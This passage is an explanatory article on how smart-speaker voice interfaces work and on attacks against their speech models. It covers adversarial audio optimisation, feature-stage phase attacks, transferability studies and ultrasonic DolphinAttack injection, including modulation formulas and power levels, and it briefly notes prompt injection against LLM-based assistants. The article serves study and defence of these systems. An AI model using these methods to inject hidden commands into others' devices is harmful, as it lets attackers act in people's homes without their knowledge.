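# Voice interfaces on smart devices and the security of the deep-learning models behind them

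## From a spoken command to a device's action

A voice user interface is the part of a device that takes spoken commands and usually answers in speech. The software that interprets a request and carries it out is called an assistant; Amazon's Alexa, Google's Gemini and Apple's Siri are the best known. Smart speakers made voice interfaces familiar, but phones, televisions, watches, earbuds and cars have them too. Several neural networks process the sound before the device acts, and each can make mistakes, including ones that someone has deliberately caused.

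### Where voice interfaces run

Edison Research surveyed 2,050 people aged 12 and over in the United States in January for *The Infinite Dial 2026* (2026). It found that 39% owned a smart speaker (an estimated 112 million people nationwide), 81% a smart television and 91% a smartphone. Among adults who had been in a car in the past month, 41% had Apple CarPlay or Android Auto, which link a phone to the dashboard. Pew Research Center's *Roughly 1 in 3 U.S. adults have a smart speaker* (2026) gives a slightly lower figure for speakers, 35% of adults. The market research firm Parks Associates, quoted in Advanced Television's *Research* (2026), reports speakers in half of all internet households, probably a higher figure because one speaker serves everyone in a home. People who own a phone or television with a microphone don't necessarily talk to it, so the figures for those devices are upper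 limits on how many people use them by voice.

Amazon has sold more than 600 million devices worldwide and says that 97% of the devices it has shipped can run Alexa+, its newest assistant, according to Storyboard18's *97% Amazon devices compatible with Alexa+ as company pushes AI assistant adoption* (2026). New hardware is selling less well, and TechInsights' *Global Smart Speaker Market Decline Continues* (2026) forecasts a 6% fall in shipments of speakers and displays for the year. Much of the recent change therefore reaches homes as new software on old hardware, which lets older speakers do new things such as order food.

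The new software is built on large language models, the kind of model behind chatbots. Amazon opened Alexa+, which uses its own Nova models and models from Anthropic, to all US Prime members on 4 February 2026, after a year of testing, according to MacRumors' *Amazon's Alexa+ Now Free for All U.S. Prime Members* (2026). It is unclear how many people talk to it. In October, Amazon (2026) wrote of "hundreds of millions" of customers for "the new Alexa experiences", but a large share of them may be typing to Alexa for Shopping, as Amazon renamed its shopping chatbot in May. That product alone had more than 400 million users in twelve months, according to Modern Retail's *Amazon says more than 400M customers have used Alexa for Shopping* (2026).

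Google announced Gemini for Home, its replacement for Google Assistant, in August 2025. Infobae's *Google Assistant desaparecerá de los altavoces de Google en 2027* (2026) reports that the old assistant will stop working on speakers and displays on 2 August 2027. Until then, switching is optional (Schenck, 2026, *Google Assistant will stop working on smart speakers and displays*). Apple (2026) introduced a rebuilt Siri, called Siri AI, in June. It can search a user's messages and emails, act across apps, and work through CarPlay and AirPods. Apple released it to the public as a beta with iOS 27 in September, but at launch withheld it from iPhones and iPads in the European Union and from China entirely.

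### One command, stage by stage

Suppose someone in a kitchen says the wake word, the phrase that makes the device start listening for commands, and then says "turn off the porch light".

The device first converts sound into numbers. *Sok* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the security of voice-controlled systems, describes how the usual microphone, a capacitive one, works. Sound waves move a small plate, which changes an electrical capacitance and produces a voltage that follows the sound. A converter then measures this voltage at regular intervals and rounds each measurement to a binary number. Apple's devices take 16,000 samples a second, according to iMore's *How 'Hey Siri' Works*. Devices with several microphones combine the channels to cancel echoes and separate sound sources. After this point the command is a list of numbers, with no label to show whether a person, a television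 or something else moved the plate.

The wake-word detector comes next and has to run all day on very little power. Apple has described its own in unusual detail. A short memory holds only the latest audio, and a small neural network on a low-power processor examines it frame by frame. For each frame, the network produces 23 probabilities: 21 for parts of the phonemes (speech sounds) in the wake phrase, one for silence and one for background. A second algorithm scores how well the sequence fits the phrase. If the score is high enough, a larger network on the main processor scores the same audio again. Apple sets the small network to miss as few wake phrases as possible and relies on the larger one to reject false detections. An earlier article, Apple's *Hey Siri*, adds that a near miss makes the detector more sensitive for a few seconds, so that it recognizes the phrase if the person repeats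 it. Sounds that resemble the phrase sometimes trigger the detector too, a problem known as accidental activation.

Once the device is awake, voice-activity detection marks which parts of the recording contain speech. *SoK* (Abdullah, Warren and colleagues, 2020), an overview of attacks on speech and speaker recognition, describes the next steps. A filter removes high frequencies, and the software splits the remaining audio into overlapping frames, usually 20 milliseconds long. At 16,000 samples a second, each frame contains 320 numbers. Most of these are of little use for telling words apart, so the software reduces each frame to a shorter list of acoustic features.

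The most common recipe, mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, begins with a Fourier transform, which shows how strong each frequency is in the frame. It then regroups the frequencies on the mel scale, which imitates the ear's finer sense of pitch at the low end. For a frequency of f hertz the usual formula is

mel(f) = 2595 · log₁₀(1 + f/700)

The first 1,000 hertz span about 1,000 mels on the mel scale, while the range from 7,000 to 8,000 hertz spans only about 140. The software then takes the logarithm of the strength in each frequency band, because people perceive loudness roughly logarithmically. Finally, it applies a cosine transform and keeps only the components that hold most of the information. Engineers wrote these steps by hand, so many recognisers compute the neural network's input with a fixed formula that training does not change.

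The speech recogniser turns the features into text. In the design that Abdullah and colleagues describe, a network assigns each frame a probability for every character and for a blank. A sound usually lasts longer than a frame, so the raw output looks like "lli-gght" or "l-iigh-tt", and a decoder has to merge the repeats and drop the blanks to reach "light". Because many strings are possible for one recording, the decoder typically uses beam search. It keeps a few of the most probable partial strings, extends each, and discards the weakest, which is fast but does not guarantee finding the most probable string. Older recognisers split the work between an acoustic model (features to phonemes), a pronunciation dictionary and a language model that rates "porch light" as more likely than "port slight". End-to-end recognisers do all of this in one trained network.

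Some devices also run speaker verification, which checks whether the voice belongs to an enrolled person. It uses much the same components as speech recognition but skips the decoding. An iPhone owner first reads five sample phrases aloud, and the phone creates a statistical representation of the voice from them. The phone then compares each new utterance with that representation and accepts or rejects it. Apple runs this check right after the wake word and again after the whole request, when there is more speech to compare.

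The assistant now has the text "turn off the porch light" and must interpret it. A traditional assistant matches the text to a known type of request, with one slot for the action and another for the device. An assistant built on a language model has more freedom in how it interprets the words and acts on them. Alexa+ passes the request to what Amazon calls "experts", which Engadget's *Amazon Prime comes with an Alexa upgrade you should know about* describes as bundles of systems, instructions and software connections, each for one type of task. Even a simple command can be misinterpreted at this stage. Google's release notes for its home app list improvements in picking the intended device, including better separation between homes when someone with more than one says "turn off all lights".

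To turn off the porch lamp, the assistant sends it an instruction through either the manufacturer's online service or a hub in the house. The Echo Dot that Amazon released in October 2026 has a built-in hub for lights, locks and thermostats. The assistant then composes a short answer, which a speech synthesiser reads out.

### What happens on the device and what happens in the cloud

The wake-word detector nearly always runs on the device, because otherwise the device would have to stream every sound it picks up to a data centre. Manufacturers differ in where they run the later steps, and on an Echo most of them run in the cloud. According to Amazon's *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy*, the speaker sends nothing until it detects the wake word or someone presses a button. It then streams the request, along with a fraction of a second of audio from before the wake word, to Amazon's servers,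 which transcribe the request, take the action and prepare the reply.

Three Echo models let users keep recordings at home until 28 March 2025, when Amazon withdrew the option, according to The Washington Times (2025). In an email to customers quoted by BGR (2025), Amazon attributed the change to new generative features "that rely on the processing power of Amazon's secure cloud". Apple has kept more of the processing on the device. Recent iPhones can recognise speech without a server, and Siri AI divides its work between models on the device and larger ones on Apple's servers, in a system called Private Cloud Compute.

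Where a model runs affects who can study it. Anyone who buys a phone may, with enough effort, extract the models stored on it. Outsiders can see only the outputs of a cloud model, and its owner can replace it overnight without telling anybody. But a flaw in a cloud model affects every speaker that depends on it.

Some newer systems combine recognition and interpretation in an audio-language model, a language model that takes sound directly as input, without a separate transcript. A network called the encoder converts the audio into a series of vectors of the same kind that the language model uses for words, and the language model processes these together with any written text. If the model also produces speech, the same computation generates the spoken reply. Combining the stages saves time and lets the assistant use tone of voice, but it removes the only point where a person or a simple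 filter could read what the device had heard before it acted. Wake-word detection normally stays separate because a large model would use far too much power to run all day. Amazon's help page, which covers Alexa+, still describes a transcript for each request, so the most widespread home assistant still has a text stage, though it is unclear from the page whether the language model works from the text alone.

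### Neural classifiers and adversarial examples

Most of these stages use a neural classifier, a function f that takes an input x and assigns a probability to each of several labels. The function contains many adjustable numbers called weights. A wake-word detector may have only two labels. A recogniser classifies one frame after another and assembles the results into a sentence. During training, a loss measures how far the output is from the right answer. The training program repeatedly computes the gradient, which shows how a small change in each weight would alter the loss, and changes all the weights slightly to reduce the loss.

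An attacker can turn the same procedure round, leave the weights alone and adjust the input. The result is an adversarial example, an input altered on purpose so that a model gets it wrong while a person notices little or nothing. In sound it goes by the name of adversarial audio. Abdullah and colleagues give the standard formulation, in which the attacker looks for the change δ that minimises

ℓ(f(x + δ), y) + c · ‖δ‖

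Here x could be a few seconds of music and y the text "turn off the porch light". The first term is the loss towards the attacker's target, and it is small when the model transcribes the altered music as that command. The second is a penalty on the size of the change, and the constant c sets how much size matters. With a large c the alteration stays faint but may fail to fool the model; with a small c it succeeds more easily and a listener is more likely to hear it. The attacker runs the audio through the model, looks at the output, adjusts δ and tries again until the model gives the wanted text. (The size of δ is only a rough stand-in for what people hear.)

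This is a targeted attack, because the attacker chose the outcome. In an untargeted attack, the attacker wants any error, so y becomes the correct transcript and the attacker raises the loss instead of lowering it. An untargeted attack can stop a device from understanding its owner, but the attacker needs a targeted attack to make the device carry out a particular command.

How hard it is to craft an adversarial example depends on what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the whole model and can compute the gradient exactly. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only what the model returns, as is usual with a commercial assistant. The attacker can then estimate the gradient from many slightly different queries, or build the example on their own model and hope for transferability, the tendency of an adversarial example made for one model to fool another.

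How the sound reaches the recogniser matters just as much. Researchers often feed an altered file straight into a recogniser, which keeps every sample intact. In an over-the-air attack, the sound has to travel from a loudspeaker across a room to a microphone. The signal weakens with distance, mixes with its own reflections from the walls and picks up noise, which may distort a carefully computed δ enough that the attack fails. An attack's success rate on files is therefore a poor guide to how well it works against a smart speaker in a room. Xu and colleagues accordingly judge attacks by the greatest distance at which they work as well as by their success rate.

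All these conditions belong in a threat model, a description of who the attacker is and what they want, know and can do. Xu and colleagues, for example, assume an attacker who knows the brand of the device and may own an identical one, but cannot break into its operating system or intercept its encrypted traffic. Such an attacker has to act through whatever reaches the microphone or through the outside services the assistant uses.

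### Design choices that matter for security

The microphone is always on so that the device can respond to voice commands, which means anything within earshot can supply input, including a television or a voice through an open window. The wake words are public, as Amazon lists the choices on its help page. Joining Alexa+ turns on Follow Up Mode on compatible devices, which lets a person make further requests without repeating the wake word. A button on the Echo cuts power to the microphones, but this also disables voice control.

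Many of these devices have no screen and require no login. Someone who buys something on a website sees the order and has usually signed in. A speaker responds with a coloured light and a spoken sentence, which don't help if nobody is in the room. Several people also share a speaker in a living room. Alexa is "built for the whole household, not just one person", an Amazon director told Modern Retail in *Amazon says customers make three times more purchases on Alexa+*. A phone can reasonably reject every voice except its owner's, but a speaker that did so would be useless to children and guests.

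Voice assistants can carry out a growing range of actions. Alexa+ can order takeaway food, book rides and schedule home repairs. Amazon says that customers complete three times as many purchases with it as with the old Alexa, but that figure dates from about a month after the US launch and may partly reflect enthusiastic early users. A misheard sentence, which used to result in the wrong song, can now spend money or operate a lock. An assistant that also reads emails and web pages is open to prompt injection, in which it follows instructions hidden in that material as if its user had given them.

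## How attacking a speech recogniser differs from attacking an image classifier

Most early research on adversarial examples dealt with image classifiers, networks that label photographs as, for example, "panda" or "stop sign". The same basic method works on speech, but several well-known findings about images don't hold for sound. Many speech recognisers also have a weak point, before the audio reaches the neural network, that most image classifiers lack.

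### Pixels and acoustic features

A typical image classifier takes a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, with a red, green and blue value for each pixel. That is 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers, for which the classifier returns one label. A five-second voice command sampled 16,000 times a second has 80,000 numbers. With a new frame every 10 milliseconds, the command has about 500 frames, for which the recogniser has to return a whole sentence.

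*A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) compares attacks on speech recognisers and image classifiers, and lists the size of audio among the reasons why attacks on speech take more computation. But its image example is a network for handwritten digits that takes only 784 values. An ordinary photograph is a larger input than the audio, so size is probably not what makes speech hard to attack.

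The processing in front of the network explains more of the difference. As Abdullah and colleagues point out in their 2020 overview, an image classifier almost always works on pixels, while many recognisers work on features that a hand-written formula computes from the sound. Brightening a pixel changes one input of the network, but changing one sound sample shifts the strength of many frequencies in that frame, and the mel scale and the logarithm then reshape the result. An attacker can still compute a gradient through these steps, but it predicts the effect of a larger change less reliably.

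Many recognisers also carry information forward from frame to frame, because the start of a sentence helps to interpret the rest. Changing the first word can alter the transcription of the fourth, so the attacker has to adjust the whole recording at once. Gradients calculated across so many frames tend to shrink to almost nothing or grow out of control, and the attack may never produce the wanted text.

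### One label against a sentence

To make an image classifier label a photograph "stop sign", an attacker has to raise one output probability above the rest. A speech recogniser outputs a set of character probabilities for each frame of audio, with no single output for a command such as "turn off the porch light". The attacker needs the probabilities over a sequence of frames to decode to those words.

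DeepSpeech, an open-source recogniser used in many of the experiments below, has 28 symbols: the letters a to z, the space and a blank. Mozilla's version divides sound into 50 frames a second, half the rate used in the count above, so a five-second command has 250 frames. That still allows 28²⁵⁰ possible sequences, a number with 362 digits.

DeepSpeech learns by connectionist temporal classification, or CTC. Its training recordings come with transcripts, but nobody has marked when each letter begins and ends, and CTC gets round this by adding up every possible timing. An alignment is a sequence with one symbol per frame, which reduces to text once the decoder has merged the repeats and dropped the blanks. For a sound x, the probability of a phrase p is

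Pr(p | x) = Σ_π ∏_i y_i(π_i)

where y_i(π_i) is the probability that the network gives to symbol π_i in frame i. The product multiplies these along one alignment, and the sum runs over every alignment π that reduces to p. The training loss is −log Pr(p | x).

Greedy decoding can miss the most probable phrase, even in a recording of only two frames. Suppose the network gives "a" a probability of 40% and the blank 60% in both frames. Greedy decoding takes the most probable symbol in each frame, gets two blanks (0.6 × 0.6 = 36%) and returns nothing. But three alignments reduce to "a", and their probabilities add up to 16% + 24% + 24% = 64%. Beam search can find "a" because it compares phrases instead of single alignments.

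For an attacker this is partly good news. The decoder's search has no usable gradient, but the CTC loss does, so the attacker can aim at a whole phrase in one go and let the optimiser pick any timing that works. The bad news is that every character counts. With images, researchers often accept any wrong label as a success. Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, dismiss the equivalent for speech as mostly uninteresting, since a recogniser that writes "sentense" for "sentence" does little to help anybody. (Someone who wants to escape automatic transcription would disagree, as the Kenansville attack below shows.)

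### How small a change has to be

Image researchers usually put a cap on how far any pixel may move. Audio researchers borrowed the idea but measure the change in decibels, which compare two amplitudes on a logarithmic scale:

difference in dB = 20 · log₁₀(amplitude of the change / amplitude of the speech)

A change 30 dB below the speech has 10^(−30/20) ≈ 0.032 of its amplitude, or about 3%, and a thousandth of its power. Whether anybody notices the change depends on where it falls. A faint hiss may disappear under a vowel but be plain in the pause before the next word.

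Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hearing the Unspoken* that pixel-style limits match hearing badly, because a perturbation can be small by such a limit and still audible, or large and completely covered by the speech. They use the signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the energy of the whole sound with that of the change (a higher ratio means a quieter change). This measure is better, but it does not show which frequencies the change occupies.

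Psychoacoustics, the study of how people perceive sound, offers a closer fit. A loud sound makes quieter ones at nearby frequencies inaudible while it lasts and for a moment afterwards, an effect called masking. MP3 compression saves space by discarding detail that masking would hide. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues, 2018) applied masking to adversarial audio. The principle is to calculate from the original recording how loud an added sound could be, at each moment and frequency, before a listener noticed it, and to keep the perturbation below that threshold. The attacker can then make fairly large changes where listeners effectively cannot hear them.

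People overlook small changes in the busy textures of a photograph too, but simply capping how much each pixel can change works well enough that most image researchers do that instead. In audio, whether an attack counts as hidden can depend on the measure chosen. Abdullah and colleagues note that psychoacoustic attacks, which aim to be inaudible, stop close to the point where the transcription flips, leaving little margin for anything that disturbs the sound. Schönherr's group carried out a white-box attack on Kaldi, an open-source recogniser, by feeding it audio files directly. They told Abdullah's group that they had not tested the attack over the air and did not expect it to work there.

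### Carlini and Wagner's attack on DeepSpeech

Before 2018, the best targeted attack on existing speech could only make a recogniser transcribe it as similar-sounding phrases, and the attack's inventors suspected that speech was much harder to attack than images. Carlini and Wagner then showed that an attacker with full access to the model, who could feed audio directly into it, could alter almost any recording so that the model transcribed it as almost any sentence.

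They attacked Mozilla's DeepSpeech as a white box. Given a recording x and a target text t, they looked for the quietest change δ that made the decoded text C(x + δ) match t exactly, with no misspelling allowed. They measured quietness by comparing the loudest point of the change with the loudest point of the recording:

dB_x(δ) = 20 · log₁₀(max |δ|) − 20 · log₁₀(max |x|)

The requirement C(x + δ) = t is all or nothing, so gradient descent cannot work with it directly. They replaced it with the CTC loss ℓ and solved

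minimise ‖δ‖² + c · ℓ(x + δ, t), subject to dB_x(δ) ≤ τ

where τ is a ceiling on loudness. Each time the optimiser found a solution they lowered the ceiling and started again from there, until it found no more. The gradient ran all the way back from the loss through the network and the acoustic features to the individual sound samples.

The test used 100 recordings from Mozilla's Common Voice collection, each with ten wrong transcriptions as targets. All the attacks succeeded, with a mean distortion of −31 dB, which the paper compares to the difference between a quiet room and a person talking. But the 95% interval ran from −45 dB to −15 dB, and at −15 dB the change has 18% of the speech's peak amplitude, which a listener would probably notice. Each extra character in the target added about 0.1 dB of distortion. Longer recordings were easier to convert, apparently because they contain more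 sounds to reuse and the optimiser can silence the rest.

The same method also handled harder and easier tasks:

| Task | Mean distortion | Share of peak amplitude |
|---|---|---|
| Speech into a different sentence | −31 dB | 2.8% |
| The same, with a loss tuned to greedy decoding | −38 dB | 1.3% |
| Speech into text at 50 characters a second | −18 dB | 13% |
| Classical music into a sentence | −20 dB | 10% |
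| Speech into no text at all | below −45 dB | under 0.6% |

The tuned loss in the second row deals with a quirk of CTC. If the output already reads "ABCX" and the target is "ABCD", the CTC loss still decreases when the optimiser makes the A more like an A. The tuned loss gives no further reward for a character once it scores higher than the alternatives, and it puts extra weight on characters that are hard to produce. It requires fixing one alignment in advance, so the results are reliable only against a greedy decoder. Beam search often returned a close but inexact match to the target, so changing only the decoder can make an attack fail.

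On images, a single step in the direction of the gradient's sign is often enough to produce an adversarial example, and a common explanation is that networks behave almost linearly over short distances. When Carlini and Wagner tried this on speech, the loss fell quickly at first but flattened out long before the transcription changed to the target. They attribute this to the feature formula and the many recurrent steps, which together make the network far from linear. A single step could make DeepSpeech transcribe audio incorrectly, but making it produce a chosen sentence required a long iterative search.

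Carlini and Wagner also found that their examples broke easily. Random noise too weak to disturb the transcription of ordinary speech removed the hidden sentence. They could make an example withstand such noise, but this increased the distortion by about 10 dB. Making it withstand MP3 compression increased the distortion by about 15 dB. None of the examples in the paper survived being played through a loudspeaker and recorded again. They concluded that the attack posed a limited real-world threat for the time being, but expected later researchers to solve the problem.

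### Attacks on the feature stage

Carlini and Wagner had to calculate gradients through the formula that converts audio into features. *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems* (Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues, 2019) describes attacks on the formula itself, which require no knowledge of the network that processes the features.

One kind of attack on speech recognisers exploits the information lost when audio is converted into features. For each frequency in a frame of audio, the Fourier transform returns a complex number a + bi, which encodes the frequency's strength and its phase, meaning where the wave is in its cycle. Most recognisers then keep only the magnitude, √(a² + b²). The pairs (3, 4), (4, 3) and (5, 0) all have a magnitude of 5, so very different waves can produce the same feature. An attacker can therefore scramble a spoken command while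 giving the network nearly the same numbers as before. People hear the result as harsh noise because listeners expect speech to be smooth.

Besides randomising the phase, the researchers inverted very short stretches of the waveform, added high tones that recognisers filter out, and sped up the speech. They tested ten speech recognition systems and two speaker identification systems. Seven of the 12 were commercial products from companies such as Google, Microsoft and IBM. They found working audio for every test phrase on every system, about 20,000 clips in all. Making a clip took a fraction of a second, and finding the first one that a given recogniser accepted took a few minutes. Most of the clips they tried playing through a loudspeaker one foot away also worked.

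This attack hides the meaning of the command but not the sound itself. Somebody in the room would hear a burst of noise and might well be suspicious, whereas a successful masking attack would give them no reason to be. The researchers also left out wake words, which recognisers are specially tuned to detect. However, the usual defence of training the network on adversarial examples can do little against this attack. The features of the noise and of the plainly spoken command are almost identical, so a network that learns to reject one will tend to reject the other.

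*Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"* (Abdullah, Rahman and colleagues, 2019), from the same Florida laboratory, uses the feature stage for the opposite purpose. The attacker is a dissident who wants to prevent a government's software from producing a usable transcript of a phone call, so any transcription error will do. The method splits speech into components, removes the faintest and recombines the rest. People barely use the faint components, but recognisers depend on them. A simple search for how much to remove needs at most 15 queries per sample. Against five recognisers, the attack had a success rate of at least 85% on single words, which stayed intelligible.

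In longer sentences, altering one phoneme, about 31 milliseconds of sound, was often enough to cause an error, and vowels were the most vulnerable. The error then spread to later words, which has no close equivalent in a classifier that returns a single label. The researchers estimated that one altered phoneme would spoil seven of the next ten words on Facebook's Wit service and two of ten on Google's standard model.

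The evidence that people don't notice the alterations is weaker. Sixty-one volunteers transcribed a phone conversation with an average accuracy of 98% on the normal parts and 90% on the altered ones. Abdullah and colleagues report no significant difference, but they used a threshold of p < 0.01 and the result was p = 0.024. By the more common threshold of 0.05, the alterations made the speech harder to understand.

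The closest equivalent for image classifiers is the image-scaling attack, which Chen and colleagues describe. A classifier with a fixed input size shrinks large pictures first, and researchers have built images that show one thing at full size and another when shrunk. The attack works regardless of which network processes the shrunken image. The main difference is that image scaling is easier to fix. A scaling method that averages all the original pixels leaves the attacker very little to exploit, while the speech formula discards phase and high frequencies on purpose. Engineers took decades to develop the features this formula produces, and replacing them without losing accuracy is difficult.

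Xie and colleagues point out that two widely used newer models, wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, learn their own features from the raw waveform, while OpenAI's Whisper still starts from a mel spectrogram, which is a fixed calculation. The 2019 tests came before all three models, so it remains unclear how well phase tricks work on a network that can use the phase.

### The dispute over transferability

Adversarial images that fool one classifier often fool another, so an attacker who builds a substitute for a company's classifier and fools it has a fair chance of fooling the original. Adversarial audio does not transfer this readily, so white-box attacks such as Carlini and Wagner's do not threaten every commercial assistant.

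In 2020, Abdullah and colleagues tested whether adversarial recordings made for one speech recogniser would fool another, under conditions that should have favoured the attacker. They trained DeepSpeech repeatedly on the same data with the same settings, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the network's starting weights. They took 98 recordings that all the models transcribed correctly and used Carlini and Wagner's method to turn them into commands such as "open the door". This produced 17,243 adversarial recordings, each of which fooled the model it was made for. None fooled another model, and the target phrase never appeared among the other models' ten most likely transcriptions. Nor did any recordings transfer between models trained with the same seed, which the researchers attribute to tiny random differences in how graphics processors carry out the training. A second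 attack method gave the same result with roughly 240,000 recordings.

Transfer did happen when the researchers made the task very easy by replacing the chosen command with the model's second most likely transcription, for instance "Mary belittled a lamb" for "Mary had a little lamb". With this change, 6.5% of the quiet examples and 40% of the louder ones transferred. With the third most likely transcription, the figures were 3% and 31%.

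Chen and colleagues disputed the conclusion a year later. They thought the failed examples were fitted too closely to one model, so they combined the same gradient method with a technique that makes the perturbation more robust to noise. They turned two-second song clips into commands for an old version of DeepSpeech, then tried them on newer versions and on Microsoft's speech service. Five of ten phrases transferred. For "turn off the light", 87 of 92 clips worked on Microsoft's service but none worked on the other versions of DeepSpeech, which is strange if transfer depends on how similar the models are.

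The added sound in these clips was loud, at 25% to 64% of the music's amplitude (signal-to-noise ratios between about 4 and 12 dB), but Abdullah's second experiment capped changes at 5%. Chen's group also counted a success when the phrase appeared anywhere in the top five guesses from Microsoft or the top ten from DeepSpeech, while a real device acts only on the first. This counting rule can't be the whole explanation, because Abdullah's group also checked the top ten and found nothing. Loudness and robustness probably explain most of the gap.

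Chen's group also noticed that in some of the adversarial clips the whole word "weather" took about 120 milliseconds, faster than anyone could say it. DeepSpeech accepted it, but there is no reason to expect another recogniser to, because it doesn't resemble the word in anybody's speech. A recording of a person saying "weather" transfers to every recogniser. The closer an adversarial clip comes to real speech, the better it should transfer, but the more likely people are to hear it.

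The most successful recent attack, described in *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), adds a synthetic voice quietly speaking the command to another recording. It then refines the mixture against several stand-in recognisers of different designs, so that the result doesn't depend on the peculiarities of one. The attacker never queries the target while preparing the audio. Several earlier black-box attacks needed between 1,500 and 300,000 queries for one example, according to the paper. When the audio was supplied as files, the attack succeeded every time on four online speech services, at an average signal-to-noise ratio of 22 dB, and on 16 open-source recognisers, at about 20 dB. It also succeeded every time over the air on two commercial voice-controlled devices, though the added command had to be louder relative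 to the recording (16 dB).

The claim that gradient-based attacks on speech almost never transfer is therefore no longer true in general, but it still holds for quiet perturbations made for a single model. At 22 dB, the added sound has about 8% of the carrier's amplitude, compared with 3% in Carlini and Wagner's basic test, although the two studies measure loudness differently, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

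In June 2026, Xie and colleagues tested an untargeted attack that garbles speech in real time. On wav2vec 2.0, the model they tuned it for, it raised the share of wrong words from 2% to almost 36%. The same attack produced up to 19% wrong words on HuBERT, while one tuned for HuBERT produced up to 12% on wav2vec 2.0. Whisper's error rate stayed within about 1.5 points of its normal 4%. Wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT both take raw sound and use CTC, whereas Whisper writes its transcript one piece at a time using context, so it can often recover from a damaged stretch of audio. The tests used audio files and only one stand-in model at a time, and a varied set like Fang's might have worked better.

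A shared base model may matter even more than a shared design. Abdullah and colleagues could find only one transfer of a gradient-based attack in the earlier literature, from Kaldi to the Chinese company iFlytek's recogniser, and they suspected that iFlytek had adapted a public Kaldi model. Adapting or fine-tuning a model may leave most of its decision boundaries unchanged. Many companies now build recognisers this way, and defences such as *TransferBreaker* (2026) address attack transfer in fine-tuned speech recognition. An attacker who can guess which public model a product was built from has a much better stand-in than one who has to train a model from scratch.

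### Cameras and microphones in use

To attack a camera, someone must place an object in its view, such as a sticker on a road sign, and the object must work from the right distance and angle and in changing light. Sound spreads through a room and reaches a smart speaker from any side. Abdullah and colleagues assume an attacker who isn't present and plays the command through another internet-connected device in the house. A clip that works once will also work on other people's devices if they use the same recogniser. Stickers have to be put up one sign at a time, but a clip inside a popular video or a broadcast could play in a great many homes on the same evening.

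The victim of a sound attack also has less to inspect. Anyone can photograph an altered sign until someone takes it down, but a sound is over in seconds. Unless the device or its maker kept the recording, the owner may find only a line in a transcript, which will show the command but not the music it was hidden in.

Physical attacks are harder to deliver by sound than by light, however. Sound degrades as it crosses a room, while Chen and colleagues describe the loss on the way to a camera as often small enough to ignore. At the time of their survey, researchers had already misled cameras with altered road signs on open streets, but had tried most physical audio attacks in rooms and offices where conditions changed little.

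The stakes can also be higher for cameras. Some help to steer vehicles, and a car that misreads a sign at speed may have a second or two to correct the mistake. A misheard command in a kitchen usually does less harm, and the assistant has time to ask for confirmation before it does anything serious. A prompt on the owner's phone is much safer than a spoken "yes", which the loudspeaker that gave the command can also supply. Voice systems can also test whether a sound came from a living person or a loudspeaker. Chen's group found no equivalent for images, since a picture of a road sign does not show whether a human or a machine altered it.

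## Microphones that pick up signals people cannot hear

Ultrasound, which is too high-pitched for people to hear, can carry a command into a device. The microphone turns it into a signal that closely resembles speech, and the recogniser transcribes that signal correctly, whereas adversarial audio relies on the recogniser making a mistake. Because the fault occurs before the signal reaches the recogniser, training a more robust one may not help.

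*Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (Giechaskiel and Rasmussen, 2020) describes a family of such attacks on sensors, including those in drones and medical implants. The attacker sends a signal that the sensor was not designed to pick up, and flaws in the hardware turn it into a false reading. Cryptography can protect a reading once it is digital, but it can't show that the reading was accurate when the sensor took it.

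### How ultrasound turns into speech inside a microphone

People hear sounds up to about 20,000 hertz (20 kHz), though most adults have a lower limit. Audio hardware is designed around the same 20 kHz limit. The microphone's signal goes through an amplifier, then a low-pass filter that removes frequencies above roughly 20 kHz, and then an analog-to-digital converter. In theory, the filter should block ultrasound.

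That would be true if the microphone and amplifier were perfectly linear, so that doubling the input doubled the output and no new frequencies appeared. Real components are only nearly linear. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *DolphinAttack*, model the output as

s_out = A · s_in + B · s_in²

where s_in is the incoming sound, A is the ordinary amplification and B is a much smaller number. At everyday volumes the squared term hardly matters. With loud ultrasound it does, because squaring creates frequencies that the original sound did not contain. Song and Mittal (2017), in *Inaudible Voice Commands*, give a simple case: if a loudspeaker plays tones of 25 and 30 kHz together, the microphone records a tone at the difference, 5 kHz, which nobody in the room hears.

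To send speech, the attacker takes a steady ultrasonic tone, called the carrier, and makes its strength rise and fall with the waveform of the speech, v. AM radio does the same with a radio wave. For a carrier of frequency f, the sound is

s_in = (1 + v) · cos(2πft)

All its frequencies lie close to f, so with f high enough people hear nothing. Squaring it gives (1 + v)² · cos²(2πft), and because cos²x = ½ + ½ cos 2x, the squared term splits in two:

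B · s_in² = (B/2) · (1 + 2v + v²) + (B/2) · (1 + v)² · cos(4πft)

The part on the right sits around twice the carrier frequency, so the low-pass filter removes it, along with the original ultrasound in A · s_in. The part on the left does not contain the carrier. Its constant makes no sound, 2v is the speech, and v² is a fairly weak distortion (5% as large as the speech term when v is 0.1). Most of the left part lies at ordinary speech frequencies, so the filter lets it through. The filter works properly, but the components ahead of it have already made an audible copy of the speech.

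Zhang's group tested the copy's quality by comparing the acoustic features of the word "Hey" before and after transmission. The distortion score was 3.1 when a phone played the word aloud and 7.6 when it was sent by ultrasound. Recognisers can usually handle scores below 8, so the ultrasonic version narrowly passes.

The squared term also makes it harder to extend the range, because halving the strength of the ultrasound at the microphone cuts the recovered speech to a quarter of its strength. Song and Mittal had to multiply the loudspeaker's power by 2.6 to extend their range against an Android phone from 2.2 to 3.5 metres, a factor of 1.6. That factor is the square root of 2.6, as one would expect if the sound simply spreads out. At that rate, doubling the distance takes four times the power.

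### DolphinAttack

Zhang and colleagues, at Zhejiang University in China, tested 16 device models and seven speech recognition systems, including Siri, Google Now, Alexa and Cortana. Their laboratory setup consisted of a signal generator, an amplifier and an ultrasonic loudspeaker facing the device's microphone. The background noise was 55 decibels, about as loud as an office. The ultrasound measured 125 decibels ten centimetres from the loudspeaker, a level that would be close to painful at an audible pitch.

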